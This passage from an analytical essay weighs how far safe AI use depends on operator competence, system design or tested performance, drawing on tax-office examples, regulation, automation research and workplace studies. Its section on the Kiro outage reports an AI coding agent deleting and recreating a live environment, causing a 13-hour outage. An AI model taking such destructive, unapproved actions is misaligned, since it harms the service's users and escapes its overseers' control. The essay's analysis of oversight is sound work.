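The formula's most serious limit is that it combines the office's gain and its clients' losses as if they belonged to the same person. In the original case, a gain of $29,000 covers fourteen uncaught errors at $2,000 each, but the fourteen clients who pay for those errors may not receive any of that gain.

The conflict is sharper with the better model, which makes errors in 1 per cent of drafts. A perfect clerk would prevent an expected loss of $20 per return, which is what it costs to employ him, so any less capable clerk costs more than he saves. The office therefore has no financial reason to check the returns even if it pays for the losses itself, and if the clients pay for them, checking saves it nothing.

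Compensation would help, and the law on learner drivers relies on it. But a client can claim only for a loss she has noticed. Money is also a poor remedy for some harms AI systems can cause outside a tax office, such as a missed cancer.

A graduated standard therefore needs a limit on the harm that a deployer may impose on others, however much the deployer gains. Let *T* be the highest acceptable expected harm to others per output. If *L* is the part of the loss that falls on other people, then e × (1 − d) × L must not exceed T, which means that:

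d must be at least 1 − T / (e × L)

The operator must meet both this requirement and the break-even rate, so the higher of the two applies. The table assumes that clients bear the whole loss and sets T at $10, another invented figure.

| Case | Break-even detection rate | Rate required by the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Dearer model | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Better model | None | 0.50 |
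| Better model, $20,000 errors | About 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Original model, $20,000 errors | About 0.97 | 0.99 |

With the cap, the better model has a competence threshold again. The clerk has to catch at least half of its errors, even though the office would make money if he caught none.

The price of the model does not affect the cap. With a more expensive model, incompetence costs the office more but is no more dangerous for the clients. Cost is therefore mostly a prudential reason to require competence. The case for making it part of a duty to others is weak unless the money belongs to somebody else, as it does when a public authority spends taxes on a system its staff cannot use properly.

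The formula cannot determine T, and a deployer who sets it alone has an interest in setting it high. One reasonable starting point is the harm people already suffer without the system. If errors in hand-drafted returns lose clients an average of $10, a $10 cap ensures that the system does not leave them worse off on average. A cap of zero would require clerks to catch every error, which no office does, with or without AI.

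A cap on the average loss also does little to limit rare disasters, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of only $10. A regulator might also limit the largest single loss. It might limit the total too, since an average loss of $10 across a million returns a year adds up to $10 million.

### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's federal government already grades its requirements by impact. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make or support administrative decisions about people, and a department's duties depend on the impact level of the system it uses. At Level I, a decision has little or no impact, and its effects are usually brief and reversible. At Level IV, the impact is very high and often irreversible. The directive would not cover a private tax office, but its clerks' work raises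 the same questions.

The April 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making required more training at each higher impact level. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft, proposed a different scale.

| Impact level | Training in the April 2023 version | Training in the November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| I | None | Training for each role in how to use the system and explain it at a high level |
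| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions | Same as Level I |
| III | Documentation, plus courses that staff must complete | Recurring training for each role, including technical aspects of the system |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a means to verify completion | Same as Level III |

Canada's government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft is evidence of what officials were considering, not of departments' current duties, because it is not the adopted text.

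The draft would have raised the minimum by requiring some training even for staff who work with a Level I system. It would also have reduced four steps to two and removed the duty to verify completion at Level IV. Officials evidently found it hard to justify requiring no training, even for minor decisions.

Neither version sets a detection rate or requires staff to show that they can find errors. The strictest rule in the 2023 version is a check that staff have completed their courses. A clerk could attend every session and still not notice that the nurse's mileage log mixes two kinds of trip. The scale therefore measures a department's training effort, which is easier to audit than competence but only loosely connected to it.

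The human role also grows with the level, which fits the graduated view well. At Levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement, so competence matters mainly for monitoring the system and explaining it to the public. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision, so competence matters for each decision.

### Restricted access to the strongest models in 2026

In 2026, access to some of the most capable AI models in the United States was temporarily restricted. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how this happened. It comes from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning advocacy organisation that is strongly critical of the administration. In April, the AI developer Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems caused alarm. An executive order of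 June 2 called for a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce applied export controls to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, which removed both from public access.

OpenAI previewed its model GPT-5.6 on June 26. At the government's request, it began with "a small group of trusted partners" and told the government who they were. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it.

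The most capable models had the tightest restrictions, which resembles the graduated view, but there is little sign that those restrictions depended on users' competence. OpenAI's notice, as the Center for American Progress quotes it, describes the partners as trusted and mentions no test of their knowledge or skill. Skill may have played some part in the selection, but while the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether it did or whether only identity, purpose and security counted. The group worries that political loyalty could count as well.

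The timing also fits a trial period better than a competence threshold. Only twelve days passed between the limited preview and the reported approval of a broad launch. OpenAI and its partners may have learned a lot about the model in that time, but the public had no chance to become more competent at using it.

The restrictions also addressed a different danger. A competence threshold protects people from incompetent users, but with a model that is good at hacking, the greater fear is a skilled criminal, who would easily pass a test of skill. *The Competence Gate* explicitly sets aside competent people with bad intentions and treats them as a matter for national security. Firearms licensing deals with the two dangers separately, with a handling test for the careless and screening for those who might misuse the weapon. Security restrictions on powerful models are therefore not evidence that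 governments think users need more skill.

### Whether capability is a useful guide

Capability can be a poor guide to how competent an operator should be. A weak system in a hospital can do more harm than a strong one that writes birthday greetings. In the invented tax figures, the original model on $20,000 returns requires a detection rate of at least 0.97, while the better model on ordinary returns has no break-even threshold. A rule based on capability alone would assign the more competent clerk to the better model, even though that clerk is needed for the original model on the $20,000 returns.

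Canada's scoring gives capability a small role too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire that determines a system's impact level, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about the system and its algorithm account for at most 32 of these points, compared with up to 52 for the impact on people and up to 55 for the data. Level II begins at 26 per cent of the maximum, so a system that scored all 32 points for system and algorithm and none elsewhere would reach only 19 per cent and remain at Level I.

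One weakness of the questionnaire is that departments that do not know an answer must choose the lowest-scoring option. A department that knows little about its system can therefore receive a lower impact level, and owe its staff less training, than one that has investigated the risks thoroughly. Defenders of the strict view would want the opposite rule, because they regard avoidable ignorance as part of the fault.

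Supporters of the graduated view can concede most of the objection and still keep capability on the list. The head of the tax office knows what the system is for and can estimate how much harm an error would do, so the head should start from the stakes. A developer releasing a general-purpose model, or a government deciding whether to allow the release, does not know whether customers will use it for greetings or for diagnoses. They can measure what the model is able to do, which at least limits what people can do with it. Capability is therefore a reasonable substitute for information about stakes until a deployer has chosen a use.

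A commentary published on Mondaq, a professional advice website, rates AI agents separately on complexity and consequence. Complexity is closely related to whether a person can understand in time what the agent is doing, while consequence depends on what the agent is able to do. The commentary recommends that companies begin with simple agents for personal tasks, move on to internal office work, and only then consider narrow uses with customers. It recommends attempting uses that are high on both scales only with a compelling business case and a very experienced team.

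The same commentary also raises a difficulty for the graduated view. The most advanced agents work so fast, and exchange so much data with other systems, that even experienced people cannot follow them well enough to intervene. Under the cap, using the original model on $20,000 returns requires clerks who catch 99 per cent of errors, and there may be no such clerk at any salary. In that case, the office can refuse the work or restrict the system to lower-stakes returns. For agents, the commentary instead recommends that other machines monitor them and alert people to problems. The people in charge then need to be competent at judging the monitoring system, and much of the safety no longer depends on the operator.

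## The view that safety should rest on the system and the organisation

Sometimes no clerk in a tax office is good enough to catch the errors that matter, and the office has to rely on the design of the system and the rules for using it. Supporters of this view think every office should start with the design and the rules, even if it can hire excellent clerks. They doubt that anyone supervises a machine well for long, and they think it unfair to make the clerk answer for a product he neither designed nor bought.

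### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. But designers make errors too, and these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator is also left with every task the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automatic system and taking over, or calling for help, when it goes wrong.

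Taking over requires skills the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator who changes a plant's output makes few adjustments and moves it smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. A former expert who now only watches may perform like the beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also start with little idea of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

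Operators also find it hard to monitor an automated system. According to the studies Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert the operator to a problem, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge also calls it "an impossible task" for operators to judge the decisions of a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than they do.

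Much of this applies to the tax office. The system drafts one-payslip returns without trouble, so the clerk is needed mainly for harder cases, such as the nurse with two employers. But he no longer drafts returns by hand, so he gets less practice applying the rules that those cases require. The office's veteran learned tax law by preparing returns herself for thirty years, while her successor will have learned it mainly by reading drafts. Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants, which she thought were relying on the skills of people who had once run them manually. Researchers have since measured a loss of skill among some users of AI systems.

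Unlike a power station operator, the clerk can put a doubtful return aside until the afternoon, and Bainbridge herself thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her argument is therefore weaker here than for an agent that files hundreds of returns in an hour.

She also did not conclude that operators need less competence. She suggested that they run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Supporters of the strict view can cite her on this point, but she departs from them on failures that develop within seconds. These require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should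 not be built.

### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame, even if they had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation, much as part of a car's body crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought the system had too much water and shut off the remaining pumps, and more than a third of the reactor core melted. Newspapers soon blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that started the accident but chose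 not to shut the reactor down.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. The stall warning then misled the crew. It stopped when the plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot began to correct the mistake. The two junior pilots had done most of their flying in aircraft that pilots mainly monitor. Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this plane.

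Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and its self-driving mode switched off the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was likely not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the backup driver with negligent homicide. VentureBeat predicted in *When AI hurts people, who is held responsible?* that the case would become a landmark. The driver pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

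None of these operators was blameless. Police said the Uber driver had been streaming a television programme, and Elish accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. Her claim is about how people divide the blame, and a handful of famous disasters cannot show how often they divide it unfairly. She also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer instead of the operators. In the 1980s, a software fault caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months on them and traced the fault to the manufacturer.

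### Oversight rules as cover

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that the law can formalise this misplacement of blame. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents about human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

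His first objection is that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. Some follow bad advice, as trials of automation bias have found. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others reject good advice. American judges often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant before trial, and in doing so they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

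Green's second objection is that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a poor system. An agency can praise the algorithm as better than its staff and then, when critics point to errors, reply that the staff have the final say. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to put such a system to use.

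He finds a contradiction in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 decision in *Loomis*. The court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, but it upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. If a score may never change a sentence, it is pointless to use it, and if it may, the judge's discretion does not remove the danger of a wrong score.

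Green would put the burden on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision, and show through experiments that staff can oversee it and make better decisions with it. The public or an accountable body, such as a city council, would then have to approve its use. If officials expect staff to overrule the algorithm often, Green thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

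Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which are harder to check than a tax return. He also cites a study of child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overruled many of an algorithm's errors. His argument is therefore strong against assuming that oversight works, but much weaker against an office that has tested its own clerks. His proposal would require the agency to pass such a test, but individual clerks would not need a licence.

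### Why negligence law fits users badly

Elish worries that the public blames operators too much. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, worries that courts will be unable to hold operators liable, leaving injured people without compensation. A court finds someone negligent only if reasonable care would have prevented the harm. If the user of an AI system could not have known that a particular output was wrong, more care would not have prevented the harm.

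Selbst distinguishes systems that copy a human ability from those meant to exceed it. Anyone can see that a self-driving car has hit something, but when a system finds patterns in medical data that no doctor can see, the doctor may be unable to tell its errors from its discoveries. The drafts in the tax office are of the first kind, since a competent clerk could have prepared the return himself. If the office used AI to predict which taxpayers will cheat, Selbst's argument would apply in full. He is also concerned about the limits of human attention, security flaws in the software, and errors that fall more heavily on some groups of people.

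Selbst does not want to free users from their duty of care. If all liability moved to manufacturers, he writes, professionals could shed their responsibilities by "buying a fancier computer". He would prefer laws that at least require AI systems to be transparent and interpretable, and thinks other kinds of regulation may compensate victims better. MacKenzie (2025), a retired American judge, is more optimistic about existing law and suggests in *AI Tort Liability* that established negligence principles may be enough even for AI agents. *Humans Outside the Loop*, an article in the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, goes further than Selbst by proposing to shift liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it. It argues that current law, including contract terms that limit liability, distances the organisations that create AI products from the harm they cause.

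What is foreseeable also depends on a person's role. The clerk cannot know in advance which draft will be wrong, but a head of office who knows the system's error rate can foresee roughly how many errors to expect and decide beforehand how to catch them or compensate the clients. The developer can foresee this too if it tests the product. That is a good reason to place duties on the head of office and the developer, even where no court could fault the clerk over a particular return.

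### Drones and reactors

Two American regulators have proposed to rely less on individual licences where machines do more of the work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the pilot of an ordinary commercial drone to pass a test and hold a personal certificate. In August 2025, it proposed new rules, Part 108, for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight, often with little manual control. These flights would no longer need an individually certified pilot. *New FAA Regulations*, a post by the drone-training company Drone U, describes the change as a shift of responsibility from the individual pilot to the organisation.

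The company would need the FAA's authorisation instead. It would have to keep detailed records, train its staff, and make sure they were qualified and fit for duty, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) explains. Some employees would also undergo a government security check. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* adds that companies would have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, get approval for the area where they fly, and generally stay below 400 feet.

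The FAA missed the April 2, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule. It sent a final text to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*) but did not make the contents public. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the rule as under review and not yet in force. The details above therefore come from the proposal.

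The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took a similar approach in Part 53, a set of rules for new reactor designs that it proposed in October 2024. Operators of existing nuclear plants must each pass the commission's examinations to get a licence. The proposal adds a class with lighter requirements, the "generally licensed reactor operator", for plants that can limit an accident without any human action. The rule itself would license these operators, with no individual application, provided that they completed their company's training and testing under a programme the commission had approved. Plants that depend on people to control an accident would still need individually licensed operators. A final rule may differ.

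Both proposals keep the training but change who is responsible for it. They relax the requirement on individuals only under fixed conditions. The reactor's owner must first show that the design is safe without human help, and the drone company must stay within its approved area. An office that buys a general-purpose AI system usually gets no comparable proof of safety, and no regulator limits what it does with the system.

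### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 shows how hard it can be to separate an operator's mistake from an organisation's. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran. A service that customers use to track their cloud spending was down for 13 hours.

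Amazon disputed the newspaper's account of the cause. It called the outage user error and blamed misconfigured access controls. The engineer's role had broader permissions than it should have, and according to Amazon the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon also said Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, and that the outage affected one service in one region. Afterwards, Amazon introduced safeguards, including staff training and mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

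Most of the public account comes from unnamed employees and from Amazon, which sells Kiro and so has a reason to defend it. Even in Amazon's version, "user error" covers two failures. The engineer may have been careless in letting the agent proceed, and somebody had given the engineer's role the power to delete a live system without a second person's approval.

The people who controlled permissions were best placed to prevent the outage. A more attentive engineer might have stopped the agent, if they had understood what it was about to do. A role with narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion whoever was on duty, and whether the request came from Kiro or a tired human. Amazon could have made this change as either developer or deployer, since it was both. Its own remedies also support this view, because they include peer review, which is an organisational rule. But peer review works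 only if the reviewer can recognise a dangerous change, so Amazon still depends on competent people.

### Uses that nobody tested

Critics object that a developer can make a product safe only for uses it has thought of. A reactor makes heat and electricity, and its designers can study how it might fail. A general-purpose AI system can draft anything from a tax return to a divorce settlement. Suppose the head of a tax office notices how well the system writes and has it advise clients on whether to close their businesses, a use the developer never tested. The developer could forbid such advice in the contract or train the system to refuse, but customers often find new uses faster than a developer can list them. Even when a system is well designed, the deployer still chooses what to use it for.

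This objection shows that developers cannot be solely responsible for safety. It is much weaker against the idea that organisations should be responsible, since the head is part of the organisation and chose the new use. Supporters can therefore accept the point about developers and ask deployers to limit what the system can do, whatever the staff ask of it.

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority took this approach in its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. The framework advises organisations to assess each use before deployment, including whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and to restrict the agent's access to tools and data. It also advises them to divide responsibility clearly among the people and companies involved, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible step. The framework also says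 organisations should train the people who use agents, and it warns about automation bias, so it does not treat design as a complete substitute for competence.

In the tax office, the agent might be able to read payslips and prepare drafts but not to file a return or change the bank account that receives a refund. The office could hold finished returns for a day before filing, so a clerk who finds a fault in one can recall the others.

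Automatic checks would also reduce the number of errors that reach the clerk. With the original model, a clerk working alone has to catch 45 of the 50 errors in 1,000 returns to stay within the $10 cap. If a separate program first catches 40 errors by redoing sums and looking up current rates, the clerk needs to catch only half of the remaining ten. But these are likely to be the hard ones, as Bainbridge argued about the tasks that automation leaves to people. A clerk who would have caught 90 per cent of all 50 errors might miss most of the last ten.

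Permissions don't help with that kind of error either. The agent stays within its limits when it deducts the nurse's drive to work, because the office allows it to prepare drafts with deductions. The office can reverse the mistake by amending the return, but only after somebody who knows the commuting rule notices it.

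## The view that tested performance and open access matter more

The views described so far disagree about who must be able to catch a system's errors. Supporters of a fourth view care first about how often the system is right. They would let the tax office use a well-tested system even if nobody there knows how it works. They also oppose strict demands on operators, because these can keep such systems from people who have no other help. The two beliefs don't have to go together, since a hospital might rely on a well-tested system and still let only doctors use it.

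### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Medicine provides the main precedent for relying on tests. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before researchers found out how it works. For decades they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Aristotle similarly argued that someone who knows only that chicken is healthy will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meats are healthy but not which meats are light.

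Supporters add that plausible theories have hurt patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that less drastic operations worked as well. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, expecting the supplements to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because more of those taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying. On this view, patients need proof that a treatment works more than they need an explanation of how it works, and the same is true of an AI system that reads scans.

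On this view, hospitals should use a system only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it. The tests should include data from varied settings to show where accuracy drops, and a trial should compare patient outcomes with the system to those under existing care. Hospitals should then keep auditing the results. If a system meets these conditions, choosing a less accurate one because it is easier to explain means some patients' illnesses go undetected.

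But a drug is a fixed molecule, while a developer can change an AI system overnight. Lithium is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because its effective dose is close to its toxic dose and doctors have to monitor the level in the patient's blood. They don't need a theory of how lithium works, but they do need to know the signs that it is doing harm.

Critics also object that a system's accuracy on its own is the wrong measure, because patients' health depends on what doctors do with the output. A less accurate system that doctors can interpret might lead to better treatment. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even a rough explanation, produced after the fact, can make a clinician and an AI system more accurate together. This is a good reason to test doctors and systems together rather than give up testing, since only a trial can show whether the explanations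 help.

### What makes an algorithm reliable

The philosopher Juan Durán has developed computational reliabilism, a general theory of when people may believe an output they cannot explain. It began as a theory of computer simulations, and Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, named four sources of reliability. Programmers can check that the code does what its design prescribes and that the results match the world. They can also vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold. The other two sources are the history of earlier successes and failures and the knowledge of experts.

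Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning. Durán argues that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm is one that produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means good enough for the purpose. Besides having a good record, the algorithm must tend to get things right across an appropriate range of new cases. Evidence of this comes from three kinds of indicator: the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice behind it, and its acceptance by the relevant communities. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), the scientific indicators include building established theories into the algorithm and having experts assess it.

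Durán's main example is a system that passed its technical tests but whose classifications still don't justify belief. In 2016, two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people. By Durán's account, it was right about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original result was not a fluke of the method. Durán still argues that the network's classification doesn't justify believing that a man is a criminal, because facial traits are no scientific basis for such a belief and developers can often produce high accuracy by choosing the data and adjusting the settings.

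A tax system could fail in the same way. Suppose the software company tests it against last year's returns and finds that 99 per cent of the drafts match. If last year's clerks regularly let nurses deduct the cost of driving to work, the system gets a high score by repeating their mistake. Someone who knows the commuting rule has to check the answers used in the test. Computational reliabilism therefore still depends on experts in the field, even though it doesn't require people to know how an algorithm works.

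The theory doesn't set a level of accuracy either. "Most of the time" could mean 51 per cent, which would be useless for tax returns, so an office would still need something like a cap on expected harm.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply the theory to medicine. They doubt that transparency can justify trust, because the program that explains a black box may itself be a black box. A doctor who sees a coloured map of the areas that supposedly drove a diagnosis still needs a reason to believe the map. But they also say that reliable knowledge is "necessary but not sufficient" to justify a doctor in acting. For example, a system may correctly find a slow-growing cancer in a man of ninety, but that finding doesn't show whether he would want an operation. They want doctors to deliberate about reliable results and be trained to work with such systems, so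 their defence of black boxes does not support leaving operators untrained.

### The sepsis model in Michigan

A well-known failure in American hospitals shows how much it matters where a system was tested. Epic, a medical records software company, supplied a model that scored patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it with little independent evidence of how well it worked. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019.

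They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to a patient without it. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but the result in Michigan was 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model raised an alert in 18 per cent of stays and still missed 67 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

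Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model the way a hospital needs to before using it. If so, hospitals need people who can tune it. Epic later revised the model, and the health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use.

The Michigan study supports the demand for tests, because a test exposed the problem. But it also shows that such testing requires knowledge of both medicine and statistics. A nurse on the ward could notice that many alerts were false, but she could not easily notice the patients the model missed, because no alert appeared for them. Being good at treating sepsis would not have helped her count them. The researchers had to decide from the records who really had sepsis, independently of the model's score, and separate useful alerts from those about patients whom doctors were already treating.

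Supporters of tested performance have to concede that somebody must be able to tell whether a test's conditions match those of actual use. In the tax office, the head or an adviser would have to ask which country's rules and which tax year the test covered. The testers may have used clean digital payslips, while the office's clients send photographs of crumpled receipts. A clerk doesn't need to know this, but the office should not rely on the test result until somebody does.

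### Who gains most from an assistant

The case for open access rests partly on evidence that the least skilled people can gain the most. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small American firms. An assistant built on the language model GPT-3 suggested replies, which the workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not yet have it.

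With the assistant, workers solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change and the quality of their work fell slightly. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. Workers also seem to have learned from the assistant. During outages, those who had used it for a few months still finished their chats faster than before they had it, although outages were rare and the estimates are imprecise.

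At this company, limiting the assistant to the most skilled workers would have excluded everyone who gained much from it. The only required training was one three-hour online session.

The conditions were favourable, however. The developer had given extra weight to the best workers' conversations when training the assistant, so beginners were relying on their colleagues' competence. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little data on a topic, and a bad reply about software usually does less damage than a wrong tax return. The study measured how much work people got done, but not what share of the assistant's errors they caught.

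How a company measures performance matters too. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in early 2024 with 5,940 first-year customer-service workers. Access to an AI assistant raised customers' ratings of the lowest-rated fifth of workers by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale and lowered ratings of the highest-rated fifth by almost 0.3. But on average, customers were just as likely to come back within three days with the same problem. The assistant made conversations more pleasant without solving more problems, probably because Alibaba had not changed its rules on what workers could offer. A tax office that judged its system by clients' ratings could make a worse mistake, because the nurse would be pleased with a deduction that was too large.

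### When the alternative is no help

Many people who would use an AI system without training have nobody competent to turn to. The Legal Services Corporation (2022), which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* that low-income Americans get no legal help, or not enough, for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems. Bonardi and Branting (2024) argue in *Certifying Legal AI Assistants for Unrepresented Litigants* that trying to find each of these people a lawyer has failed and will keep failing, because there are too many of them. Most American states forbid anyone but a lawyer to give legal advice, usually on the grounds that bad advice does harm. Bonardi and Branting accept that a chatbot can leave people worse off than no help at all, especially because they have no lawyer to correct it.

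They propose certifying the system instead of the user. Developers would test an assistant on public sets of legal questions, separately for each task, and a regulator or independent body would set the required accuracy. Assistants that passed could give advice on those tasks without breaking the rules. One difficulty they list is data contamination, where test questions end up in a system's training data. The system may then do well on the test from memory but fail on a new case.

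Whether access does more good than harm depends on how much users gain, how often they are led into mistakes, and how serious those mistakes are. In an invented example, 100 taxpayers cannot afford an accountant, and each would miss a $600 refund if they did their returns alone. A chatbot gets the refund for 90 of them and leads the other ten into mistakes that cost $2,000 each. The group gains $54,000 and loses $20,000, so a ban on untrained users would leave it worse off. If each mistake cost $6,000, the losses would be $60,000 and the ban would leave the group better off. The example compares the chatbot with filing alone because these taxpayers can't hire an accountant, even though an accountant might have made only one mistake.

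### What licences cost

Research on occupational licensing suggests what might happen if the law required operators to hold a licence. *Occupational Licensing* (White House, 2015) reviewed studies of American professions and reported that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16 per cent. Stricter rules went with significantly higher prices in nine of 11 studies, but with better quality in only two of 12. If tax clerks needed a licence to work with AI, their office would probably have to pay them more and raise its fees. Some clients would then use a chatbot at home instead, with no clerk to check the result.

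Quality is hard to measure, though, and licensing has sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found that when American states began to license midwives in the early twentieth century, deaths among mothers fell by roughly 7 per cent. Midwives could kill a patient through ignorance of basic hygiene, which training could correct. The evidence against licensing therefore does not show that every licence fails, but it is a reason to ask what a particular licence would teach and what harm it would prevent.

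Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) makes a different case against licences. It discusses licences for developers, not users, in response to a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to license work on the most capable models. The writer used to chair the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio and television stations. In his experience, licences came to protect the companies that held them more than the public. They were also hard to enforce, because people could run a pirate radio station with a laptop and a cheap transmitter. Free models that anyone can download create the same problem for AI, and he concludes that licensing is "insufficient as the primary solution".

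The proposals to license ordinary users would be even harder to enforce, since there are far more users than developers. Brookings still calls for a new federal agency and for standards on the effects of all AI systems, whether or not their developers hold a licence. These standards would follow the commission's treatment of a talking Elmo doll, which had to meet limits on radio interference however its makers designed it. Such rules fit the idea of tested performance well but give less support to access without conditions. Brookings discloses that it receives unrestricted donations from Google, Meta and Microsoft.

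### Risks to oneself and to others

The argument for open access is strongest for people who risk only their own interests. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may interfere with a person's choices to protect others, but not merely for that person's own good. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge but might not be harmed, Mill thought others should warn him and let him decide. A taxpayer who uses a chatbot for her own return, or a patient who asks one about his own rash, is in much the same position. They need to know that the answer may be wrong and what they could lose, which is much less than a licence would require.

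The tax clerk's position is different because the nurse did not choose the system and may not know that the office uses one. Neither the clerk nor the head was free to risk her loss. They owe her evidence that her return is likely to be right, from a competent check or from tests that included people like her. Her consent would help only if she had a real alternative and knew roughly how often the system makes mistakes.

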